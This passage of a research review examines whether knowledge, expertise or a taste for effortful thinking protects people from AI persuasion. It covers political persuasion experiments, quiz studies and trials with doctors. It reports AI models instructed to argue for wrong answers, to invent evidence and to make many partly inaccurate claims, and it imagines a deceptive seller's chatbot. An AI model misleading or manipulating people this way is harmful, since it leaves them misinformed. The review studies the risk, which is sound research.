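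The general evidence on persuasion knowledge mostly fits the model. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that in most studies persuasion knowledge made people try harder to cope with persuasion and lowered their opinion of what marketers were doing, though the findings varied considerably. But *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) showed that thinking about persuasion can make people view a seller more favourably if the tactic is credible. Warnings can also backfire, because people who expect a very persuasive appeal sometimes agree in advance to protect their self-esteem (Wood and Quinn, 2003, *Forewarned and forearmed*).

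### Willingness to think

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, which dates from the 1980s, links persuasion to how much mental effort people spend on a message, which they call elaboration. People who make the effort examine the arguments and come up with objections, while others may rely on cues such as how authoritative the speaker seems. Effort depends on both ability and motivation, and expertise provides only ability. At the end of a long day, a pensions adviser may skim a claim about pensions that she could easily have refuted.

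Need for cognition is a person's general tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire about, for example, whether people prefer complex problems to simple ones. It differs from both intelligence and expertise. Someone who does logic puzzles for fun may have a high need for cognition but know nothing about pensions.

The model predicts that people who like thinking will be persuaded more than others by strong arguments and less by weak ones, so they won't resist persuasion in general. If AI's advantage comes largely from the number of factual claims it makes, as some experiments with voters suggest, these people may take in more of the claims and be persuaded more. Thinking hard is also poor protection against a false statistic that sounds plausible. Someone who enjoys puzzles can notice that a conclusion does not follow, but she needs topic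 knowledge, or the patience to look things up, to notice that a figure is wrong.

Zaller accepts that engaged citizens can argue back against messages they dislike, but he doubts they do so often enough in politics to affect public opinion much.

### Testing tailored messages and conversation with AI

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to test two popular ideas about what makes persuasion work. One is that messages fitted to the individual persuade better, and the other is that people change their minds more when they engage actively with an argument. These ideas are hard to test with human persuaders, because a person who tailors a message or holds a conversation also changes many other things about the encounter.

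The researchers ran two online experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. Participants answered three policy questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to move them away from their own position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message customised to the person's demographic details and political views
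- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no new arguments and asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves

Control groups read a message or had a chat about board games. Everyone then answered the policy questions again.

The first three of the four approaches had similar effects, although Argyle and colleagues had expected each approach to work better than the one before it, starting with the generic message. The treatments generally moved people about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on immigration. The researchers estimated that the experiments could reliably detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points, so customisation and conversation may have small benefits that the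 experiments missed.

The chatbot also had participants' personal details in both kinds of conversation. The customised message is therefore the best comparison for isolating the effect of conversation, and conversation had no clear advantage over it either.

These results fit poorly with the effortful thinking account, which implies that an exchange that makes people engage with strong arguments should persuade them more. But six turns of conversation may not have made people think much harder than reading did. Or conversation may have made some participants more receptive and others better at arguing back, leaving the average unchanged. The published comparisons can't show whether this happened, because they divide participants by their starting opinions and not by topic knowledge or need for cognition.

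Rational updating fits the results better. The core arguments were much the same across conditions, and people who get the same evidence should change their views by similar amounts, however it is presented. The motivational interview, which contained no new evidence, was the least persuasive.

Participants were paid survey-takers who had the message in front of them whether it came as text or as chat, so reception was presumably high in both formats and chat had little room to improve it. Under the receive-and-accept model, any advantage of AI conversation should therefore appear among people who would have scrolled past a written message.

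The experiments provide less evidence about the risk of tailored selling described in economic theory, because GPT-4 adapted its arguments to people's age, party and similar details but not to what each person knew, and it had no prices to adjust. Later models are also far more capable than GPT-4, and longer conversations might have different effects.

### Predictions

Rational updating and Zaller's receive-and-accept model can both predict that novices change their views most when talking with a chatbot, so that result alone would not favor either model. Their predictions differ for messages that people welcome. A confident expert who updates rationally changes their views little in response to any message, whereas in Zaller's model politically aware people resist mainly the messages that go against their loyalties.

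| Account | What protects people | Prediction for conversations with AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational updating | Well-founded certainty about the topic | Novices move a larger share of the distance to the message | Certainty makes no difference to the share of the distance people move |
| Receive and accept | Political awareness | Once everyone pays attention, the least aware move most towards messages that conflict with their loyalties | Aware people accept such messages as readily as others |
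| Persuasion knowledge | Recognising the motive and the tactics | Topic experts who suspect nothing can move as much as novices | People who spot the motive move as much as people who miss it |
| Effortful thinking | Motivation and ability to examine arguments | People with a high need for cognition move more for strong arguments and less for weak ones | The quality of the arguments matters equally to everyone |

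## How far political knowledge reduces AI's effect on voters

Rational updating and the receive-and-accept model both predict that people who know less about an issue will change their views more after talking with a chatbot. The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (published June 2026, revised November) that tested AI against champion debaters. AI's lead over human persuaders was about a quarter smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Another team looked for differences by political interest and news habits and detected none.

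These experiments mostly measure how far people's views shift. Because policy questions rarely have an agreed right answer, the experiments can't show whether less informed voters are more likely to end up wrong. Only one of the studies gave participants a chance to give up money.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people online for nearly 19,000 text conversations. Some participants talked to a human persuader and some to an AI persuader, while a control group talked to an AI about a nonpolitical topic. In the three studies of political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after discussing it for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

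The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to some of the best debaters in the world. The "selected laypeople" in the table were the top performers in a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

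| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they were about 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The 4.1-point lead comes from an analysis that compares debaters only with the AI persuaders in the same study. By that method, AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points instead of 4.6.

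AI had much less of an advantage in earlier research. A December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found no clear overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Better models probably explain part of the change. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. An experiment with an older model in a similar setting had found no significant difference.

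Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more.

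The result shows that AI's lead extends beyond rating scales to donations, although the sums were tiny and a gift to a children's charity is not a loss in the way that an inflated repair bill is. The finding about knowledge comes from the studies of attitudes, so it doesn't show whether less informed people also gave more.

### How much difference knowledge made

Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' issue knowledge before the conversations. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with less issue knowledge and 5.4 points among people with more. These figures probably describe people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of knowledge, because the researchers use those percentiles in a matching comparison of people's earlier attitudes. If so, the difference in AI's lead between the least and best informed participants could be larger than 1.6 points.

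The researchers tested 14 traits in this way. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive about half the time. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests, and the result for political knowledge easily met it.

The figures describe AI's lead, not how far AI moved either group in total. Suppose that human persuaders move less informed people either somewhat more or somewhat less than better informed people. Adding the reported leads to these invented human effects gives very different pictures:

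| | Less informed | Better informed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: human persuaders | 8.0 pp | 6.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
| Case A: AI | 15.0 pp | 11.4 pp | 3.6 pp |
| Case B: human persuaders | 5.0 pp | 8.0 pp | −3.0 pp |
| Case B: AI | 12.0 pp | 13.4 pp | −1.4 pp |

In case A, AI widens an existing gap. In case B, AI moves the better informed more, and the gap between the groups narrows. Case B could arise if less informed people found human persuaders hard to follow. The result therefore supports the claim that AI widens the gap, but only if human persuaders already move less informed people nearly as much as others, or more.

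Knowledge also offered limited protection. Better informed people still moved 5.4 points further with AI than with a human, a lead less than a quarter smaller than the one among less informed people. The researchers divided participants by each of the 14 traits into 49 overlapping subgroups, and AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them. AI also led on all ten policies.

The other trait that remained significant after the correction was people's attitude before the conversation. AI's lead was 8.7 points among those who initially agreed less with the proposal and 3.7 points among those who agreed more. Part of this gap may be a ceiling effect, since someone who already rates a proposal at 95 can go up by only 5 points. If better informed participants also tended to start out more favourable, the same ceiling could explain some of the apparent effect of knowledge.

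How knowledge is measured also matters, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not describe the questions they used to measure it in their main text. A quiz would measure factual knowledge, while a self-rating would partly measure confidence. If people update rationally, confident people will change their views less even when their confidence has no basis, so a self-rating could produce this pattern without any real difference in knowledge.

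### Why AI was more persuasive

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

Slowing the replies was easy, but the models did not keep closely to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day with a formula:

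new limit = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of planned conversations already finished, and M is the average length so far. If they wanted an average of 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the new limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

The constraint eliminated AI's lead, leaving the slowed AI and the coached debaters equally persuasive (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.7 to 1.6 points). The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version, although their conversations had about the same number of turns.

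The researchers think the number of factual claims explains the differences in persuasiveness. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Participants who talked to the slowed AI gave ratings about 12 points lower out of 100 for both the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood were lower by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

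Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had already found signs of this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates. They then compared the candidate preferences of people who had talked to AIs on opposite sides. In Canada, the difference was 10.0 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but only 4.2 points when they told the AI to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, the same instruction reduced the difference from 9.9 points to 2.2.

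In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 42,000 people in Britain, many of whom took part more than once. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

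Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their experiments were smaller. The amount of information may also help explain the different results. Argyle and colleagues kept the core arguments much the same in both formats, whereas Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared a 200-word message with a conversation that could include much more information.

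The number of claims may not fully explain persuasiveness. Slowing the AI changed the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have had some other advantage.

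Chen and colleagues also failed to confirm that telling a model to use information makes it more persuasive overall, though they used the same instruction as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In their first study, the instruction slightly raised the estimated effect of Claude, Gemini and Grok but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. This shows that the instruction does not work for every model. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves don't persuade people, since a model can make many claims without being told to.

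If claims do matter, they could explain why knowledge makes a modest difference. Suppose an expert has already heard 40% of any persuader's claims and a novice has heard 10%. An AI that makes 37 claims would give the novice about 33 new ones and the expert about 22. A debater who makes 5 claims would give the novice 4.5 new ones and the expert 3. The AI would therefore give the novice about 29 more new claims than the debater would, and the expert about 19 more.

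This explanation works only if every new claim adds about the same amount of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasiveness against claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. On that scale, AI's lead depends on the ratio of its new claims to the debater's, which is 7.4 for both the novice and the expert. The lead would then be no larger among novices, and something else would have to explain the difference that knowledge made.

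AI's speed might make political knowledge less useful against it than against a human. A better informed person may know a good answer to an argument but need time to recall it, and a 294-word reply that appears instantly leaves little time before the next point. This would tend to give AI a larger lead over human persuaders among the better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite, so any such effect was outweighed by others.

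### True and false claims

Accuracy matters more when a persuader makes many claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They also compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. But instructing models to use facts and evidence made some of the most persuasive ones less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions.

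The researchers also estimated what would happen if a campaign chose the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. Such an AI would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven false or misleading claims, compared with about one for the average AI persuader in the project.

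When the researchers told one model to invent evidence whenever that would help, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so inaccuracy does not seem to be what makes these models persuasive. The inaccuracies look more like a by-product of making many claims. If so, a campaign would have no reason to prefer false claims, but it might not bother to remove them either.

Participants' reactions gave persuaders little reason to be accurate. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

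These are averages over all participants, so a few well-informed people may have spotted the errors while the rest did not. Topic knowledge ought to help with this more than anything else, because someone who knows the size of the health budget can notice a wrong figure for it. But one conversation may contain dozens of figures from different parts of a subject, and few people know enough to check more than a handful from memory.

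False information may lead a voter to a position she would also have reached with accurate information. For example, someone might support a carbon tax partly because of an invented statistic, when accurate statistics would have convinced her too. To measure who ends up misinformed, researchers need to test people's factual beliefs as well as their support for a policy.

### Interest, news habits and education

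Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, looked for differences between voters and found few. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering on each topic, participants either talked to a chatbot for three minutes or had no conversation. Some chatbots had instructions to argue for one side, while others used the same models without them.

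Chatbots that were not instructed to take sides had no detectable effect on people's positions, even when the researchers had picked models with a known political leaning. Those instructed to take a side shifted positions by 10.6 percentage points more than those that were not. The average effect across both kinds was 3.5 points.

Aldahoul and colleagues preregistered six traits that they thought might change the effect: party, political interest, breadth of news sources, familiarity with language models, trust in them and belief in their neutrality. When they combined all the conversations, only party remained significant after correction for multiple tests. People were persuaded less when the chatbot argued against their own party, as one would expect from the receive-and-accept model. Political interest, breadth of news sources and familiarity with language models made no detectable difference.

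How much this tells us depends on how large a difference the experiment could have detected. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.7 points for the average effect of 3.5 points. If half the participants were high in some trait and half were low, the difference in effect between the two halves would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference only if it were at least about 3.8 points, which is more than the entire average effect.

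Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was 23% smaller among better informed people. A reduction of that size in a 3.5-point effect would be 0.8 points, far too small for this experiment to detect. It recorded only support or opposition, and only after the conversation, so its estimates were less precise than they would have been with ratings from before and after. Its researchers also stopped recruiting early because they were unlikely to find an effect from chatbots without instructions. That was sensible, but it left fewer people for comparing different kinds of voters.

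The traits are not very good measures of knowledge either. People can follow politics avidly because they enjoy the contest and still know little about a particular tax proposal. Someone who reads five news sites may find the same story on each. Familiarity with language models is knowledge of the persuader, not the topic, and a person who uses chatbots every day may not know that a particular chatbot has instructions to argue for gun control. The results are therefore better evidence that AI can persuade engaged voters than that knowledge makes no difference.

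Lin and colleagues used a more open-ended method, a causal forest, to search for differences in how participants responded to the AI. A causal forest builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits participants into groups that respond differently. A trait counts as important if the trees split on it often and early. The researchers supplied 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, including education and political interest but no test of knowledge.

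In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI, and people with more trust moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less. Neither education nor political interest ranked first in either country. But this analysis was exploratory, and the main Canadian condition had only 766 participants, which is few for a method that has to learn the pattern from some people and test it on others. The top trait also differed between the two countries, so the rankings may be due in large part to chance.

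The project with 707 issues had enough participants for a much better test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested political knowledge by asking how many members the UK Parliament has and how often voters elect them. They gave the answers to some of the AI systems, along with details such as age, party and education, to help the systems tailor their arguments, but did not use the answers to compare well-informed and poorly informed people.

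Tailoring added only about 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. This result is still useful, because we might expect a persuader that knows who is ill-informed to exploit that. But these persuaders, like Argyle and colleagues' chatbot, could not adjust prices, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of tailored selling.

### Familiar candidates and unfamiliar questions

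Another way to look for an effect of knowledge is to compare subjects most people know well with ones they know little about. Lin and colleagues ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics, comparing participants who had talked to AIs on opposite sides. Preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump differed by 2.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Among the 193 Massachusetts participants who did not start with strong views, support for the ballot measure differed by 22.7 points.

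Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, but presumably few had thought much about regulating psychedelics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues mention similar evidence from campaigns run by people, in which information about a candidate persuaded voters more when they knew less about that candidate, a pattern that fits rational updating.

But the two American experiments differ in other ways. Most voters can take their view of a presidential candidate from their party, while many have no such guide on psychedelics. The 22.7-point figure also leaves out people who began with strong views. Such people can still move a long way in at least one direction. Strong opponents of the measure moved 14.8 points towards it compared with a control group, while strong supporters moved only 5.6 points away from it.

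Even if knowledge explains the contrast between topics, it need not explain differences between people. Massachusetts voters may all have known so little about the measure that the better informed had almost no advantage. If so, persuasive AI would pose the greatest risk in obscure contests where nearly every voter is a novice, such as ballot questions and local elections, and the gap between better and less informed voters there could be quite small.

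### How long the effects last

Most of AI's effect on attitudes wears off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people in the studies of attitudes re-rated the policies. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

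If the difference between less and better informed people shrank at the same rate as the lead, about 0.4 of the original 1.6 points would remain. This is only a guess, because the paper's main text does not break down the later results by knowledge. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

More of the effect persists after shorter periods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A conversation shortly before an election could therefore matter much more than one months earlier. The lasting effect also suggests that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

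Repeated conversations might sustain or even increase the effect, but these experiments can't show whether they do. Hackenburg and colleagues let people take part in several sessions, but each session within a study was on a different issue.

Outside a paid experiment, people would also have to choose to talk to the chatbot, and those who know least about politics may be the least willing. A campaign's chatbot might move the less informed voters who talk to it by 15 points and the better informed by 11.4, as in case A above. If one in ten less informed voters and one in five better informed voters agreed to talk to it, the average shift across each whole group would be 1.5 points for the less informed and 2.3 for the better informed.

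## Expertise and wrong AI advice on questions with right answers

On questions with known answers, unlike most policy questions, researchers can see whether an AI corrected someone's mistake or led them into one. They can measure how often people who are wrong accept correct advice and how often people who are right reject bad advice. Both rates matter because someone who ignores all advice avoids being misled but also gains nothing from correct advice.

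Evidence on whether expertise protects people from wrong AI advice is mixed. People who rated themselves as more expert were no better at resisting a chatbot's wrong arguments. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong computer suggestions better than beginners did, but they still accepted many of them.

A fall in accuracy can be a misleading measure of how easily people are persuaded, because experts have more correct answers to lose. Suppose an expert working alone gets 90% of questions right and a novice gets 60%. A chatbot then argues for the wrong answer every time and talks each of them out of half their correct answers. The expert drops 45 points to 45%, and the novice drops 30 points to 30%, although they were equally easy to persuade. A fair comparison measures what share of the people who start with the right answer keep it.

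### Paid persuaders and wrong answers

The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues also included 354 human persuaders, who earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting. Like Claude, they argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 pp |
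| Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 pp |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for wrong answers as when it argued for right ones. This is partly a ceiling effect, since people who already follow good advice 85% of the time can't improve much. But wrong advice also left people less accurate than those who worked alone. Human persuaders cut accuracy by 7.8 points, and Claude cut it by about twice as much. In a follow-up study, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 cut it by 17.5 points.

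Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly 1 point per question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it. They went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before that happened and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Trust in the human persuaders did not fall in the same way.

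This suggests that knowing one answer for certain can protect people from wrong advice on later questions, because it shows them that the adviser is unreliable. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice Claude giving a wrong answer. Their main analyses also did not compare people who knew more with people who knew less, and they leave the role of prior knowledge to future research.

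### Advisers with a track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues examined both trust and expertise in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people in a trial run got only 47% of them right. One asks what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the boat and puts it in the water. (It falls.)

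Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, which tested how much that record mattered, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In some versions, participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

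The table shows how many participants the adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation, grouped by the adviser's earlier record. The adviser was an AI model in every row except the last.

| Experiment and type of fifth question | Right answers revealed? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
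| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: participant sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, both advisers argued for a wrong answer, and the labels "always wrong" and "always right" describe only their record before it. The 10-point difference between the figures of 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance (p = .35), so it doesn't show that people prefer an adviser that is always wrong. More worryingly, both advisers talked a large share of people out of correct answers in which those people had been, on average, 95% confident.

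Feedback helped people resist an adviser that had always been wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to wrong advice from one with a good record. When participants had seen proof that the chatbot was right four times in a row, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had seen no such proof. A dishonest seller could exploit this with a chatbot that gives accurate answers about things customers can check, such as delivery times, and misleading answers about things they can't.

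Feedback also worked less well when people were unsure of their own answer. In Experiment 1, participants learned that the chatbot had been wrong on all four previous questions, yet it still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, they noticed the mistakes but did not identify the motive, since they thought honest error was about as likely as instructions to mislead.

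The AI's arguments added to the effect of its answer. In Experiment 3, some people saw only a one-line message from the AI giving what it called the correct answer. Without feedback, this message changed the minds of 16% to 19% of them, less than half the share who changed their minds after a conversation.

Experiment 4 compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the humans persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, a lead of 13 points for right answers and 30 for wrong ones. The difference between those leads was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the results from Liu and colleagues. Other people's poor arguments for false claims seem to partly protect us from believing them, and AI may remove some of that protection.

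These persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in most real conversations. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, were not allowed to look anything up, and had little personal stake in questions about canoes and rocks.

### Whether expertise helped

Jones and colleagues asked participants how much experience they had in physics, logic and probability. Those who reported more were more accurate and more confident in those subjects, but they were no better at resisting persuasion. Experience was not significantly related to persuasion in physics (p = .65), logic (p = .92) or all three subjects combined (p = .40). In probability, people with more experience were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036), but this may well be due to chance, given that several tests were run.

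Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, did predict resistance in the three experiments that measured it. An adviser's success rate was about 4 points lower for each additional standard deviation in a person's score. Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully may therefore be more useful than expertise.

That conclusion is open to doubt for several reasons. The first three experiments used psychology students with an average age of about 21, and only 3% of experience ratings were "advanced". Self-rated experience was also a poor guide to knowledge. It predicted accuracy, but the published coefficient implies that accuracy rose by less than 2 points for each one-unit increase in the rating. If the "experts" knew barely more than the other participants, they had little extra knowledge to help them resist wrong advice.

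How the researchers chose questions may also have hidden some of the benefit of knowing a subject. Participants discussed the questions they were least sure of or the ones they were surest of, depending on the experiment. Someone who knew a lot of physics and was unsure about only three questions could still end up discussing one of those three. In everyday life, that person would be unsure less often than a novice, so there would be fewer chances for a chatbot to mislead her.

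The comparison between expertise and need for cognition also rests on one result being significant and the other not, without a direct test of the difference. Need for cognition was one of ten traits on a questionnaire. After correction for multiple tests, its link with whether people changed their answer was not quite significant (p = .054), but its link with how much their confidence shifted was still significant.

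The experiments do give some indirect evidence that knowledge helps. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimated how often an AI adviser would win over people with different levels of confidence:

| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 60% |
| Incorrect | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made people who were right noticeably harder to persuade, but it made much less difference to people who were wrong. Perhaps people who are confidently right often have good reasons, which they can use against a bad argument. But confidence alone is a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were wrong 45% of the time when they said they were at least 90% sure of an answer.

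### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors are a better test of expertise because they have qualifications and years of practice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

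Doctors whose AI gave flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose AI gave sound ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

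The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and no group worked without AI. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the benefit of right advice rather than harm from the errors. With only 22 doctors in each group, the trial was also too small to usefully compare junior and senior doctors.

A study without random assignment shows the harm more directly, because the doctors answered before they saw any advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with extracts from medical sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

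Despite that improvement, there were some serious mistakes. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These are small numbers, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support in the sources. But the pattern suggests that an expert's habit of checking sources can backfire, because a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it doesn't settle the question.

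Almost half of these doctors had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Chanda and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every level of experience, but they did not report whether senior doctors were better at rejecting wrong answers.

### Junior and senior radiologists

The clearest figures on seniority come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

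| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 pp |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 pp |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 pp |

The accuracy of the most and least experienced radiologists differed by 2.6 percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right and by 25.7 points when they were wrong. Experience helped mainly in the most senior group, and even they got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

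The researchers prepared the suggested ratings in this experiment themselves, without a real AI. The radiologists could not question the suggestions or hear arguments for them, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that can defend its mistakes. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites a similar finding by Kücking and colleagues that non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations from AI support for clinical decisions.

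Good advice, by contrast, narrows the gap. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors diagnosed five cases before and after seeing a language model's suggestions. Specialists did better than recently qualified doctors at first, but the researchers found no significant differences once everyone had seen the suggestions. There were only seven doctors at each level, so some difference may have remained undetected. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among less experienced non-specialists, while senior doctors and specialists gained less.

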